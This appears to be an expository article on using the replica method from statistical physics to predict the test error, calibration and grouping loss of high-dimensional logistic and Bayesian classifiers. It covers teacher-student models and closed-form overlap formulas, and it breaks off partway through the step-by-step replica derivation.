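# The replica method for predicting the test error and calibration of high-dimensional classifiers

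## What does the method predict, and in what setting?

The replica method is a way to calculate how a large system behaves when some of its parts are random but fixed. It comes from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic alloys whose atoms interact with random, unchanging strengths. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, credit its central trick to Sam Edwards, who credited Mark Kac. A training set is also random but fixed, because chance decides which examples it contains and training uses only those examples. Elizabeth Gardner used this parallel in the 1980s to calculate how perceptrons, single-layer neural networks, learn. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, reviews the work that followed. Physicists still apply the method to new models. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, used it to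 calculate how much data a simplified attention layer (a central component of language models) needs before its parts take on separate roles.

For a linear classifier, the method takes the number of samples per weight, the amount of label noise and the strength of the penalty on large weights. From these it predicts the fraction of new inputs that the trained classifier will mislabel, and the gap between the classifier's predicted probabilities and the true ones. It predicts the actual values for a typical training set, whereas most learning theory gives upper bounds for the worst one.

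### Where the classical picture breaks

Statisticians built the classical theory for problems with few variables and plenty of data, as Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) recall in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. The theory holds the number of weights $d$ fixed and lets the number of samples $n$ grow. For logistic regression, the standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, it predicts that the fitted weights centre on the true ones, with errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A formula based on the Fisher information, which measures how much the data reveal about each weight, gives the size of those errors. A common rule of thumb is to have five or ten samples per weight before relying on these results.

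Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, fitted a logistic regression with n = 4000 and d = 800, or five samples per weight. The fitted weights scattered around about 1.5 times their true values. In a second experiment, fitted weights whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of 4.75, where the classical formula gives 2.66, and 10.8% of their p-values were below 5%. Oversized weights push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the model can assign a probability near 0 or 1 to an outcome that is quite uncertain.

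Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that the unpenalised logistic estimate does not exist once d/n passes a sharp threshold, which depends on the strength of the signal. Past this threshold, some hyperplane separates the two classes of training points perfectly, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow without limit.

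Standard corrections have the same problem. Harrell's bootstrap, a common one, refits the model on resampled data to correct its apparent performance. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) shows that with many predictors and a weak signal, this method can overestimate how well the model separates the classes and underestimate its Brier loss (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities). Classical Bayesian theory also fails. It holds d fixed, in which case the posterior distribution over the weights approaches a Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate and stops depending on the prior. *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out* (2026) derives the posterior of a single weight when n and d are comparable. This posterior is the prior multiplied by a Gaussian factor, so it continues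 to depend on the prior.

### Teacher, student and the proportional regime

The replica calculation needs a definite source of data. The usual choice has a *teacher*, a hidden weight vector that generates the labels, and a *student*, the classifier that trains on them. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, use this version:

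$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I/d), \qquad w_* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(w_*\cdot x + \tau\,\xi), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Each input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d, so the teacher's score $w_*\cdot x$ has variance close to 1 in any dimension, and $\tau$ is the noise level in units of the signal. The noise flips 14.8% of the labels at $\tau=0.5$ and 35.2% at $\tau=2$. This setting is much simpler than real data, since the inputs have no structure and the decision boundary passes through the origin, but it is enough to study the puzzle.

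The *proportional regime* lets n and d go to infinity together with $\alpha = n/d$ fixed. Unlike in the classical limit, the error in each weight does not shrink to zero. In a logistic model with inputs of this scale, one sample carries at most 1/(4d) of Fisher information about any one weight, so n samples carry at most $\alpha/4$. At $\alpha = 10$, the classical standard error is at least 0.63 for weights whose typical size is 1, and collecting more data does not reduce it if d grows in proportion. The errors do not cancel in the score either, because the error in the student's score on a new input has variance $\lVert \hat w - w_*\rVert^2/d$, an average of d terms that each stay of order one.

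In this limit, individual weights remain uncertain, but averages over all d of them converge to fixed values that determine the test error. The limit is also a good approximation at ordinary sizes. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) compared the infinite-size formula for the noiseless teacher with simulations at d = 1000 and found a perfect match over a wide range of sample ratios and penalties.

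### Four ways to assign a probability

A probabilistic classifier turns an input into a number $\hat f(x)$, its probability that the label is 1, and predicts label 1 when that number exceeds one half. The yardstick is the *oracle*, the true probability given the teacher's weights:

$$f_*(x) = P(y=1\mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_*\cdot x}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The oracle still makes mistakes, because the noise is irreducible. Its error rate is $\arctan(\tau)/\pi$, which gives the two percentages above.

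*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training. It picks the single weight vector

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \left[\sum_{\mu=1}^n \ell(y^\mu, w\cdot x^\mu) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right], \qquad \ell(y,z) = \log(1+e^{-yz}),$$

and reports $\hat f_{\rm erm}(x) = \sigma(\hat w\cdot x)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function.

The convention in this formula matters for every later value of $\lambda$: the loss is a sum over samples, with no factor 1/n, and the penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the squared norm. Many authors average the loss instead, and their $\lambda$ is then smaller by a factor of n. The summed form suits the proportional regime because the curvature of the summed loss along any one weight stays of order one, so a $\lambda$ of order one competes with it on equal terms. (Anyone who goes back to Clarté and colleagues should know that they print the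 risk with a factor 1/n, while their final equations match the summed loss.)

The *Bayes-optimal classifier* does not commit to one weight vector. It weighs every w by its posterior probability given the training set $\mathcal D$, using the true noise level and the true prior, and averages the resulting predictions:

$$\hat f_{\rm bo}(x) = \int \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\tau}\right) P(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw, \qquad P(w\mid \mathcal D) \propto \prod_{\mu=1}^n \Phi\!\left(\frac{y^\mu\, w\cdot x^\mu}{\tau}\right)\mathcal N(w\mid 0,I).$$

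The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest average test error of any classifier that uses the same training data. Practitioners can't build it because they don't know $\tau$ or the distribution that produced the teacher.

*Empirical Bayes* is a more practical method that also averages over a posterior, but with an assumed likelihood $\sigma(y\,w\cdot x)$ and an assumed prior $\mathcal N(0, I/\lambda)$. It chooses $\lambda$ to maximise the *evidence*, the probability that the assumed model gives to the observed labels. A scale factor multiplying the score inside $\sigma$ could also be tuned, but Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, point out that a change of variables absorbs it, so only $\lambda$ needs to be chosen. The assumed model is wrong here because the teacher uses $\Phi$ and the student uses $\sigma$,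 though the two curves are close, with $\sigma(z)\approx\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,z)$. A logistic student that had fully learned the teacher would therefore have a weight vector in the same direction as the teacher's and about $1.6/\tau$ times as long.

### Accuracy and calibration

The *0/1 test error* is the probability that the predicted label of a fresh input differs from its actual label. It ignores how sure the classifier was. The *calibration error at level p* measures that:

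$$\Delta_p(\hat f) = p - \mathbb{E}\left[f_*(x)\mid \hat f(x) = p\right].$$

Suppose a classifier assigns probability 0.9 to label 1 for a thousand inputs, and 800 of them have that label. Then $\Delta_{0.9} = 0.9-0.8 = +0.1$, and the classifier is overconfident at that level. When $p$ is above one half, a positive $\Delta_p$ means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. When $p$ is below one half, the meanings are reversed. The *expected calibration error* is the average of $|\Delta_{\hat f(x)}|$ over inputs.

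If that classifier is logistic, doubling all its weights keeps the sign of every score, so the predicted labels and the test error do not change. But odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so the reported probability rises from 0.9 to 0.988, and the calibration error at the new level is +0.188. The length of the weight vector therefore has a large effect on confidence without affecting accuracy.

Good calibration has limited value on its own. In this model, a classifier that predicts a probability of one half for every input has zero calibration error but is useless. Calibration error is also an average over all inputs that receive the same predicted probability p. If half of those inputs have a true probability of 0.6 and half have 1.0, predicting 0.8 for all of them counts as perfect calibration.

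Still, calibration distinguishes classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. For $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, Clarté and colleagues give test errors of 0.148 for the oracle, 0.173 for the Bayes-optimal classifier and 0.174 for logistic ERM with a vanishing penalty. The difference of 0.001 between the last two is little reason to compute a posterior. But the Bayes-optimal classifier has zero calibration error at every confidence level, while logistic ERM is visibly overconfident.

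Classical theory does not predict this effect. With d fixed, the calibration error of unpenalised logistic regression fluctuates around zero and is about as likely to be negative as positive. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that in the proportional regime, when n/d is large enough, this error is positive at every confidence level between one half and one, even when the student has the same logistic form as the teacher.

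### One measure for all the classifiers

Minimising a function and averaging over a posterior look like different problems. The replica method treats them as one, through a probability distribution that physicists call a *Gibbs measure*:

$$P_\beta(w) = \frac{1}{Z_\beta}\exp\!\left(-\beta\left[\sum_{\mu=1}^n \ell(y^\mu, w\cdot x^\mu) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right]\right).$$

The term in brackets is the training risk, which serves as an energy. The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and the normalising constant $Z_\beta$, the integral of the exponential over all $w$, is the *partition function*.

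As $\beta$ increases, weight vectors with more than the minimal risk lose probability exponentially fast. With $\lambda>0$ the logistic risk is strictly convex and has one minimiser, $\hat w$, so the limit $\beta\to\infty$ corresponds to ERM: the measure concentrates on $\hat w$, and $-\tfrac1\beta\log Z_\beta$ tends to the minimal training risk. At $\beta=1$, the exponential of minus the logistic loss is exactly the likelihood $\sigma(y\,w\cdot x)$, and the exponential of minus the penalty is a Gaussian prior without its normalising constant. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) gives this interpretation of the two factors. Replacing the loss with $-\log\Phi(yz/\tau)$ and setting $\lambda=1$ gives the true posterior.

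| Classifier | Loss $\ell(y,z)$ | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ | free | $\to\infty$ | $\sigma(\hat w\cdot x)$ |
| Bayes-optimal | $-\log\Phi(yz/\tau)$ | 1 | 1 | average of $\Phi(w\cdot x/\tau)$ |
| Empirical Bayes | $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ | maximises the evidence | 1 | average of $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ |

ERM and empirical Bayes thus use the same energy at different temperatures. The evidence equals $(\lambda/2\pi)^{d/2}Z_1$ because it includes the prior's normalisation. Maximising $Z_1$ alone would always drive $\lambda$ to zero.

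### Why the logarithm comes before the average

Derivatives of $\log Z_\beta$ give the relevant averages. For instance, the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $-\beta/2$ times the mean squared norm of the student's weights, and a similar method gives the weights' alignment with the teacher. These two quantities, called *overlaps*, determine the test error and calibration of ERM.

But $Z_\beta$ depends on the training set, so a prediction for typical data needs some average over training sets, and the order of operations matters. Adding one sample multiplies $Z_\beta$ by a factor, the mean of $e^{-\beta\ell}$ on that sample under the measure fitted to the earlier ones. So $Z_\beta$ is a product of n random factors and $\log Z_\beta$ a sum of n terms. Products of many random factors swing wildly; sums, divided by their length, usually settle. Physicists describe a quantity that settles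 in this way as *self-averaging*: in a large system, almost every draw of the randomness gives nearly the same value. The target is therefore the *free entropy*

$$\phi = \lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\log Z_\beta .$$

Zdeborová and Krzakala use a toy case to show the error that comes from averaging Z before taking the logarithm. Let Z equal $e^{-d}$ for one training set in every d, and $e^{-2d}$ for all the others. At d = 100, 99 training sets out of 100 have $\tfrac1d\log Z=-2$, and the average of $\tfrac1d\log Z$ is -1.99. The average of Z is about $e^{-100}/100$, whose logarithm divided by d is -1.05, because the one remaining training set contributes almost all of that average. The error does not shrink as d increases, since the first quantity tends to -2 and the second to -1.

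Differentiating $\log\mathbb{E}Z_\beta$ instead of $\mathbb{E}\log Z_\beta$ gives an average that weights each training set by its own $Z_\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, that average concentrates on the training sets that are easiest to fit, so it describes a student whose data are unusually easy to fit. Physicists call the version with $\log\mathbb{E}Z_\beta$ *annealed* and the correct one, with $\mathbb{E}\log Z_\beta$, *quenched*. Because the logarithm is concave, the annealed value is still useful as an upper bound on the free entropy.

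The quenched average is much harder to compute, because the logarithm keeps us from doing the Gaussian integrals over the inputs. We can do these integrals for whole-number powers of $Z_\beta$, and the replica trick recovers the average of the logarithm from the averages of those powers.

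## How do a few overlaps fix the test error and the calibration?

For the ERM student $\hat w$, the two overlaps are

$$m = \frac{\hat w\cdot w_*}{d}, \qquad q = \frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{d}.$$

For Gaussian inputs, the test error and the calibration follow from the two overlaps $m$ and $q$ by a short geometric argument. The overlaps themselves are the solution of a set of self-consistent equations.

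### Two scores with a known covariance

Take a fresh input $x$. The teacher gives it the score $u = w_*\cdot x$ and the student gives it the score $s = \hat w\cdot x$. Both are weighted sums of the same d independent Gaussian coordinates, so together they follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Each coordinate has variance 1/d, so the covariance of the two scores is $\sum_i \hat w_i w_{*i}/d = m$, and

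$$(u, s) \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & m\\ m & q\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

The input must be fresh because training has adjusted $\hat w$ to the training inputs. For a training input $x^\mu$, $\hat w\cdot x^\mu$ is not a sum of independent terms, so the training error needs a different formula.

With Gaussian inputs, this is exact in any dimension if one uses the actual inner products of the two weight vectors (and $\lVert w_*\rVert^2/d$ in place of 1). The limit of large $d$ only makes $m$ and $q$ the same for almost every training set. Bai and colleagues used this in simulations with $d = 100$ to compute each fitted classifier's calibration error directly from its weights, without a test set.

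The label is $y=\mathrm{sign}(u+\tau\xi)$, so for any dimension $d$, a test statistic that depends on the input only through the two scores and the label is an average over three Gaussian variables, $u$, $s$ and $\xi$.

### The test error is an angle

The student makes a mistake when $s$ and $u+\tau\xi$ have opposite signs. The noisy teacher score $u+\tau\xi$ has variance $1+\tau^2$, and its covariance with $s$ is still $m$, so their correlation is $\cos\theta = m/\sqrt{q(1+\tau^2)}$.

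Two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\cos\theta$ behave like the projections of one random point in the plane onto two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$. The point comes from a round Gaussian cloud, so all its directions are equally likely. The projections have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of width $\theta$. That happens with probability $2\theta/2\pi$, which gives

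$$\varepsilon = \frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{q(1+\tau^2)}}\right).$$

Aubin and colleagues give the formula for noiseless labels, where $\tau=0$. When the student equals the teacher, $m=q=1$ and the formula gives the oracle's error, $\arctan(\tau)/\pi$.

The student enters only through $r = m/\sqrt q$, the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the teacher's.

### The calibration error also depends on the length

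A logistic student reports probability $p$ exactly when its score is $s = \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so computing the calibration error at $p$ requires the average true probability among inputs with that score.

Conditioning one Gaussian variable on another gives a Gaussian again. Given $s=\mathrm{logit}(p)$, the teacher's score has mean $\mu = (m/q)\,\mathrm{logit}(p)$ and variance $v^2 = 1-m^2/q$. The true probability at teacher score $u$ is $\Phi(u/\tau)$, which is the chance that $u+\tau\xi$ is positive. Averaging over $u$ as well gives the chance that a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v^2+\tau^2$ is positive, and that is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{v^2+\tau^2})$. The result is the formula of Clarté and colleagues:

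$$\Delta_p = p - \Phi\!\left(\frac{(m/q)\,\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\sqrt{1-m^2/q+\tau^2}}\right).$$

Since $m/q = r/\sqrt q$, the calibration depends on the student's length $\sqrt q$ as well as its angle to the teacher. From here on, the student's *norm* means $\sqrt q$, its length in units of the teacher's. At a fixed angle, a larger norm shrinks the argument of $\Phi$, so for any reported $p$ above one half, the true frequency falls towards one half and $\Delta_p$ rises towards $p-\tfrac12$.

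For labels that follow a logistic curve instead of $\Phi$, the average has no closed form, but it is still a one-dimensional integral. Bai and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb E_Z\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_*\rVert}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\,r\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\lVert w_*\rVert\, Z\right), \qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

for inputs whose coordinates have variance 1. They point to two ways in which this can drift away from zero. The multiplier in front of $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ may be wrong, because the student is too long or too short for its angle. The random term may also shift the average even though its own mean is zero, because $\sigma$ is curved. Above one half the logistic curve bends downwards, so a spread of scores around a positive value lowers the average probability.

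The same conditional probability gives the other common test measures. With $z$ a standard Gaussian variable, the average logistic loss on new data is

$$2\,\mathbb E_z\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{r z}{\sqrt{1-r^2+\tau^2}}\right)\log\!\left(1+e^{-\sqrt q\, z}\right)\right].$$

The expected calibration error is the average of $|\Delta_p|$ when $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is Gaussian with variance $q$. Both depend on the angle and the length.

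The length only sets the scale of the student's score, however. The best probability given the score is $\Phi\big(r z/\sqrt{1-r^2+\tau^2}\big)$ with $z=s/\sqrt q$, and rescaling the weights does not change it. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) proves a general version for any continuous label curve. Its predictor multiplies the normalised score $z$ by the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the true weights, adds Gaussian noise multiplied by the sine, and averages the label curve over the noise. Among all functions of the student's score, this predictor is closest to the true probabilities under every Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures that includes squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It adds more noise when the student is badly aligned, so the best probabilities are then closer to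 one half.

### A worked case: ten samples per weight

Return to the case of $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, where logistic regression with a vanishing penalty has a test error of 0.174. Inverting the error formula gives

$$r = \sqrt{1+\tau^2}\,\cos(0.174\,\pi) \approx 1.118\times 0.854 \approx 0.955,$$

an angle of about 17 degrees. For the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose error is 0.173 and whose predicted labels also come from a single weight vector in this limit, the same inversion gives 0.957.

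The student's test error is within 0.026 of the oracle's, even though the angle between student and teacher is 17 degrees. With noiseless labels, this angle would give an error of 17.2/180, or 9.6%. The noise alone flips 14.8% of labels. The two do not add up to 24.4%, because the student and teacher disagree mostly on inputs near the teacher's boundary, where the noisy label is nearly random and even the oracle is often wrong. Test error is therefore not very sensitive to differences between classifiers on noisy data.

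The calibration formula then gives the norm at which a student with this angle would be exactly calibrated at a chosen level. Setting $\Delta_p=0$ and solving,

$$\sqrt{q} = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\Phi^{-1}(p)}\cdot\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+\tau^2}}.$$

At $p=0.75$ the first factor is 1.099/0.674 = 1.629 and the second is 0.955/0.581 = 1.643, so the norm is about 2.7. The table shows results for students with the same angle but other norms. Mean confidence is the average probability that the student assigns to its predicted label.

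| Norm $\sqrt q$ | Test error | $\Delta_{0.75}$ | $\Delta_{0.9}$ | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.174 | −0.067 | −0.064 | 0.778 |
| 2.68 | 0.174 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.821 |
| 3.53 | 0.174 | +0.055 | +0.053 | 0.857 |
| 5.00 | 0.174 | +0.109 | +0.135 | 0.895 |

All four students are right on 82.6% of new inputs. The shortest claims too little and the longest claims nearly 90%.

The row for 3.53 uses the norm that Clarté and colleagues found numerically for unpenalised logistic regression at this noise level, in the limit of infinite data per weight. A perfectly aligned student of that norm would be close to calibrated, since with $r=1$ the calibrating norm at $p=0.75$ is 3.26. At an angle of 17 degrees, the same norm produces an overconfidence of 0.055. So a student can be overconfident even when its norm is no larger than that of the infinite-data solution, if the norm is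 too large for its angle. The fitted logistic classifier is overconfident at these settings, and if that holds at $p=0.75$, the formula implies that its norm is above 2.7.

No single norm calibrates this student at every level. Calibration requires a norm of 2.62 just above $p=0.5$, 2.82 at $p=0.9$ and 3.25 at $p=0.99$, because the logistic function approaches 1 more slowly than $\Phi$. The mismatch between the two functions is small in the middle range, where most of the disagreement between the four rows comes from differences in norm.

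### Inputs with the same confidence are not alike

Calibration only compares $p$ with an average, but Clarté and colleagues derived the whole joint distribution of three confidences for the same new input: $a$ from the oracle, $b$ from the Bayes-optimal classifier and $c$ from logistic ERM.

The Bayes-optimal classifier fits into the same geometry. Let $\hat w_{\rm bo}$ be the average of the weights over the true posterior. For a fresh input, a weight vector drawn from the posterior has a score that is Gaussian around $\hat w_{\rm bo}\cdot x$, with variance $1-q_{\rm bo}$, where $q_{\rm bo}=\lVert\hat w_{\rm bo}\rVert^2/d$. Averaging $\Phi$ over this Gaussian, as before, gives

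$$\hat f_{\rm bo}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat w_{\rm bo}\cdot x}{\tau'}\right), \qquad \tau'^2 = \tau^2+1-q_{\rm bo}.$$

The scores of the teacher, the posterior mean and the ERM student are jointly Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & q_{\rm bo} & m\\ q_{\rm bo} & q_{\rm bo} & m\\ m & m & q\end{pmatrix}.$$

Several entries coincide because, given the training data, the teacher is itself distributed as a draw from the true posterior. Its overlap with anything computed from the data therefore matches that of the posterior mean. (For the same reason, the Bayes-optimal classifier has zero calibration error.) Each confidence is an increasing function of one score, so a change of variables gives the density:

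$$\rho(a,b,c) = \frac{\tau\,\tau'\;\mathcal N\big((\tau\Phi^{-1}(a),\ \tau'\Phi^{-1}(b),\ \mathrm{logit}(c))\,\big|\,0,\Sigma\big)}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(a))\;\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(b))\;c(1-c)},$$

with $\varphi$ the standard Gaussian density. To check the part that concerns the oracle and the Bayes-optimal classifier, they trained the latter with approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm that computes its predictions in this limit, at d = 1000. The histogram over ten million test inputs agreed with the formula.

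The density describes how inputs with the same predicted probability differ. The student in the table with norm 2.68 is exactly calibrated at 0.75. The inputs to which it assigns that probability have teacher scores with mean 0.39 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}\approx0.30$. Their true probability is $\Phi(u/0.5)$, which runs from about 0.58 to 0.92 for the middle two thirds of these inputs and averages 0.75 over all of them.

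The Bayes-optimal confidences of the same inputs are far less spread out. Their scores have variance $q_{\rm bo}-r^2$, which is only a few thousandths here, and the middle two thirds of the confidences lie between roughly 0.72 and 0.78. The logistic student therefore comes close to ranking inputs as the Bayes-optimal classifier would, and most of the information it lacks is also missing from the training set.

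The two sets of confidences have the same mean, even for a badly calibrated student, because the variance $q_{\rm bo}-r^2$ of the Bayes-optimal score and the $\tau'^2$ inside $\Phi$ add up to $1-r^2+\tau^2$, the same total as for the oracle. In this limit, logistic regression therefore has the same calibration error whether we compare it with the Bayes-optimal classifier or with the truth.

Statisticians call the loss from this spread the *grouping loss*. *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that it can be large even for a calibrated classifier with optimal accuracy. The grouping loss is hard to measure on real data because the true probabilities are unknown. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) estimates a lower bound on it for language models by comparing error rates across subgroups of answers with the same confidence score.

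In the Gaussian model the grouping loss has a closed form. The square of a true probability is the chance that two independent labels of the same input are both 1. The two noisy teacher scores behind those labels have correlation $1/(1+\tau^2)$. For two inputs that share only their student score, the correlation drops to $r^2/(1+\tau^2)$. Two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $c$ are both positive with probability $\tfrac14+\arcsin(c)/2\pi$, so the average variance of the true probability at fixed confidence is

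$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\left[\arcsin\frac{1}{1+\tau^2}-\arcsin\frac{r^2}{1+\tau^2}\right].$$

For the logistic student at $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, this variance is 0.017, so the typical gap between the true probability and the average for its group is 0.13. The mean squared distance between the student's probabilities and the oracle's is the sum of this variance and the average of $\Delta_p^2$. That average is about 0.001 for a norm of 3.53 and 0.007 for a norm of 5, so perfect recalibration would remove less than a third of the distance in either case. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no calibration error, but its mean squared distance from the oracle is still 0.017.

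## How does the replica trick average the logarithm of the partition function?

The overlaps $m$ and $q$ determine the test error and the calibration, and the overlaps come from the free entropy, which is an average of $\log Z$ over training sets. The replica trick trades that average for averages of powers of $Z$:

$$\mathbb E\log Z=\lim_{k\to 0}\frac{\mathbb E Z^k-1}{k}.$$

For small $k$, $Z^k=e^{k\log Z}$ equals $1+k\log Z$ plus terms of order $k^2$, so $(\mathbb E Z^k-1)/k$ tends to $\mathbb E\log Z$ as $k\to0$. (Physicists usually write $n$ for the power, but here $n$ counts samples.) In large systems $\mathbb E Z^k$ grows or shrinks exponentially with $d$, so it is easier to work with $\tfrac1k\log\mathbb E Z^k$, which has the same limit.

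The identity is exact, but it only helps because the average of $Z^k$ is easier to calculate when $k$ is a positive integer. Then $Z^k$ is the partition function of $k$ copies of the student, called *replicas*, all with the same training set, and the average over Gaussian inputs becomes an ordinary Gaussian integral. The replica trick is to do the calculation for positive integers $k$ and then let $k$ go to zero in the resulting formula.

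### A case with a known answer

Let $Z=e^h$, where $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. The average of $\log Z$ is $\mu$ by construction. The moments of this log-normal variable are $\mathbb E Z^k=e^{k\mu+k^2s^2/2}$, so

$$\frac1k\log\mathbb E Z^k=\mu+\frac{k s^2}{2}.$$

As $k\to0$ this gives $\mu$, the right answer. At $k=1$ it gives $\log\mathbb E Z=\mu+s^2/2$, the annealed value, which is too large.

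The power $k$ sets how much influence the unusual training sets have. The annealed average weights each training set by $Z$, while a general power weights it by $Z^k$, which approaches 1 for every training set as $k$ approaches 0.

The gap between $\tfrac1d\log\mathbb E Z$ and $\tfrac1d\mathbb E\log Z$ need not close as $d$ grows. If $\log Z$ is Gaussian with mean $d\mu$ and variance $ds^2$, the first quantity is $\mu+s^2/2$ and the second is $\mu$ in every dimension. A sum of many weakly dependent terms would have a mean and variance that scale with $d$ in this way.

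### From magnets to perceptrons

Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson used replicas in a 1975 theory of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms freeze in random directions. The average magnetisation is zero, so it can't be used to detect the freezing. But two replicas with the same random interactions freeze in similar directions, so Edwards and Anderson used the overlap between replicas instead. The overlap $q$ in the classifier problem derives directly from theirs.

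In the same year David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick solved a model of a magnet in which every atom interacts with every other. They assumed that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap, and found an entropy of $-1/(2\pi)$ per atom at zero temperature. This is impossible because each atom has two discrete states, and the entropy of discrete states can't be negative. Giorgio Parisi corrected the solution from 1979 onwards by letting different pairs of replicas have different overlaps.

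In papers of 1987 and 1988, Gardner swapped the roles of the variables. Physicists had treated the interactions of a network as fixed and the states of its neurons as fluctuating, but she fixed the input patterns and let the weights fluctuate. She calculated the fraction of all weight vectors that assign the right labels to $n$ random patterns with random labels, and found that it drops to zero at $n=2d$, in agreement with a count that Thomas Cover published in 1965. With Bernard Derrida she extended the method to weight vectors that make some errors, and in 1989 they used a hidden perceptron, the teacher, to supply the labels. The method could then predict how well a student does on new inputs.

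### The setting for the general calculation

The calculation works for any loss and any likelihood, because both enter only as a factor that multiplies the weight of each candidate $w$. Call this factor $P_g(y\mid z)$ for a label $y$ and a score $z$. For a loss it is $e^{-\ell(y,z)}$, and the partition function is

$$Z=\int dw\; e^{-\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2/2}\prod_{\mu=1}^n P_g(y^\mu\mid w\cdot x^\mu).$$

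This is the Gibbs measure at $\beta=1$. To change the temperature, we replace $\ell$ by $\beta\ell$ and $\lambda$ by $\beta\lambda$, and ERM is the limit $\beta\to\infty$. The teacher's label probability is $P_0(y\mid u)=\Phi(yu/\tau)$, which the student's factor need not match.

The derivation below follows Aubin and colleagues, who treat general losses, priors and teachers. Its fifth step uses a shortcut that avoids inverting a matrix.

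### The calculation, step by step

Step 1: copy the weights. For a whole number $k$, the $k$-th power of an integral is an integral over $k$ independent copies of the variable:

$$\mathbb E Z^k=\mathbb E\int\prod_{a=1}^k\left[dw^a\,e^{-\lambda\lVert w^a\rVert^2/2}\right]\prod_{\mu=1}^n\prod_{a=1}^k P_g(y^\mu\mid w^a\cdot x^\mu).$$

The expectation is over the inputs, the labels and the teacher, and this step is exact. The copies are independent for a given training set, but the expectation couples them because they all fit the same examples.

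Step 2: average over the data. The samples are independent, so the average is the $n$-th power of the average for one sample. Hold the teacher and all the copies fixed and draw one input. The teacher's score $u=w_*\cdot x$ and the students' scores $s^a=w^a\cdot x$ are then jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariances equal to the overlaps

$$Q_{ab}=\frac{w^a\cdot w^b}{d},\qquad a,b=0,1,\dots,k,$$

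where the index 0 stands for the teacher. One sample contributes

$$I_k(Q)=\sum_{y=\pm1}\mathbb E_{(u,s^1,\dots,s^k)\sim\mathcal N(0,Q)}\left[P_0(y\mid u)\prod_{a=1}^k P_g(y\mid s^a)\right],$$

and the data contribute $I_k(Q)^n$. This is the step that makes the problem tractable. With two replicas and a thousand weights each, the integrand depends on three thousand numbers, but the data factor depends on them only through the six entries of a symmetric $3\times3$ matrix. For Gaussian inputs the step is exact in any dimension. For other inputs with independent coordinates, the central limit theorem makes it approximately true when $d$ is large.

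Step 3: sort the weights by their overlaps. All weight configurations with the same matrix $Q$ get the same data factor, so $\mathbb E Z^k$ is an integral over $Q$ of $I_k(Q)^n$ times the total prior weight of the configurations that have those overlaps. To calculate that weight, insert for each pair $a\le b$ a delta function that forces $w^a\cdot w^b$ to equal $dQ_{ab}$, and write it as a Fourier integral:

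$$\delta(dQ_{ab}-w^a\cdot w^b)=\int\frac{d\hat Q_{ab}}{2\pi i}\;e^{-\hat Q_{ab}\left(dQ_{ab}-w^a\cdot w^b\right)},$$

with $\hat Q_{ab}$ running along the imaginary axis. The new variables $\hat Q_{ab}$ are the *conjugates* of the overlaps. They act like Lagrange multipliers, since a larger $\hat Q_{ab}$ favours copies that are more aligned. This step is exact too.

Step 4: factorise over the weights. Once the conjugates are in place, the exponent $\sum_{a\le b}\hat Q_{ab}\,w^a\cdot w^b$ is a sum over the $d$ coordinates, and so is the penalty. The integral over $d(k+1)$ weights therefore splits into $d$ identical integrals over $k+1$ numbers, one for the teacher and one for each copy:

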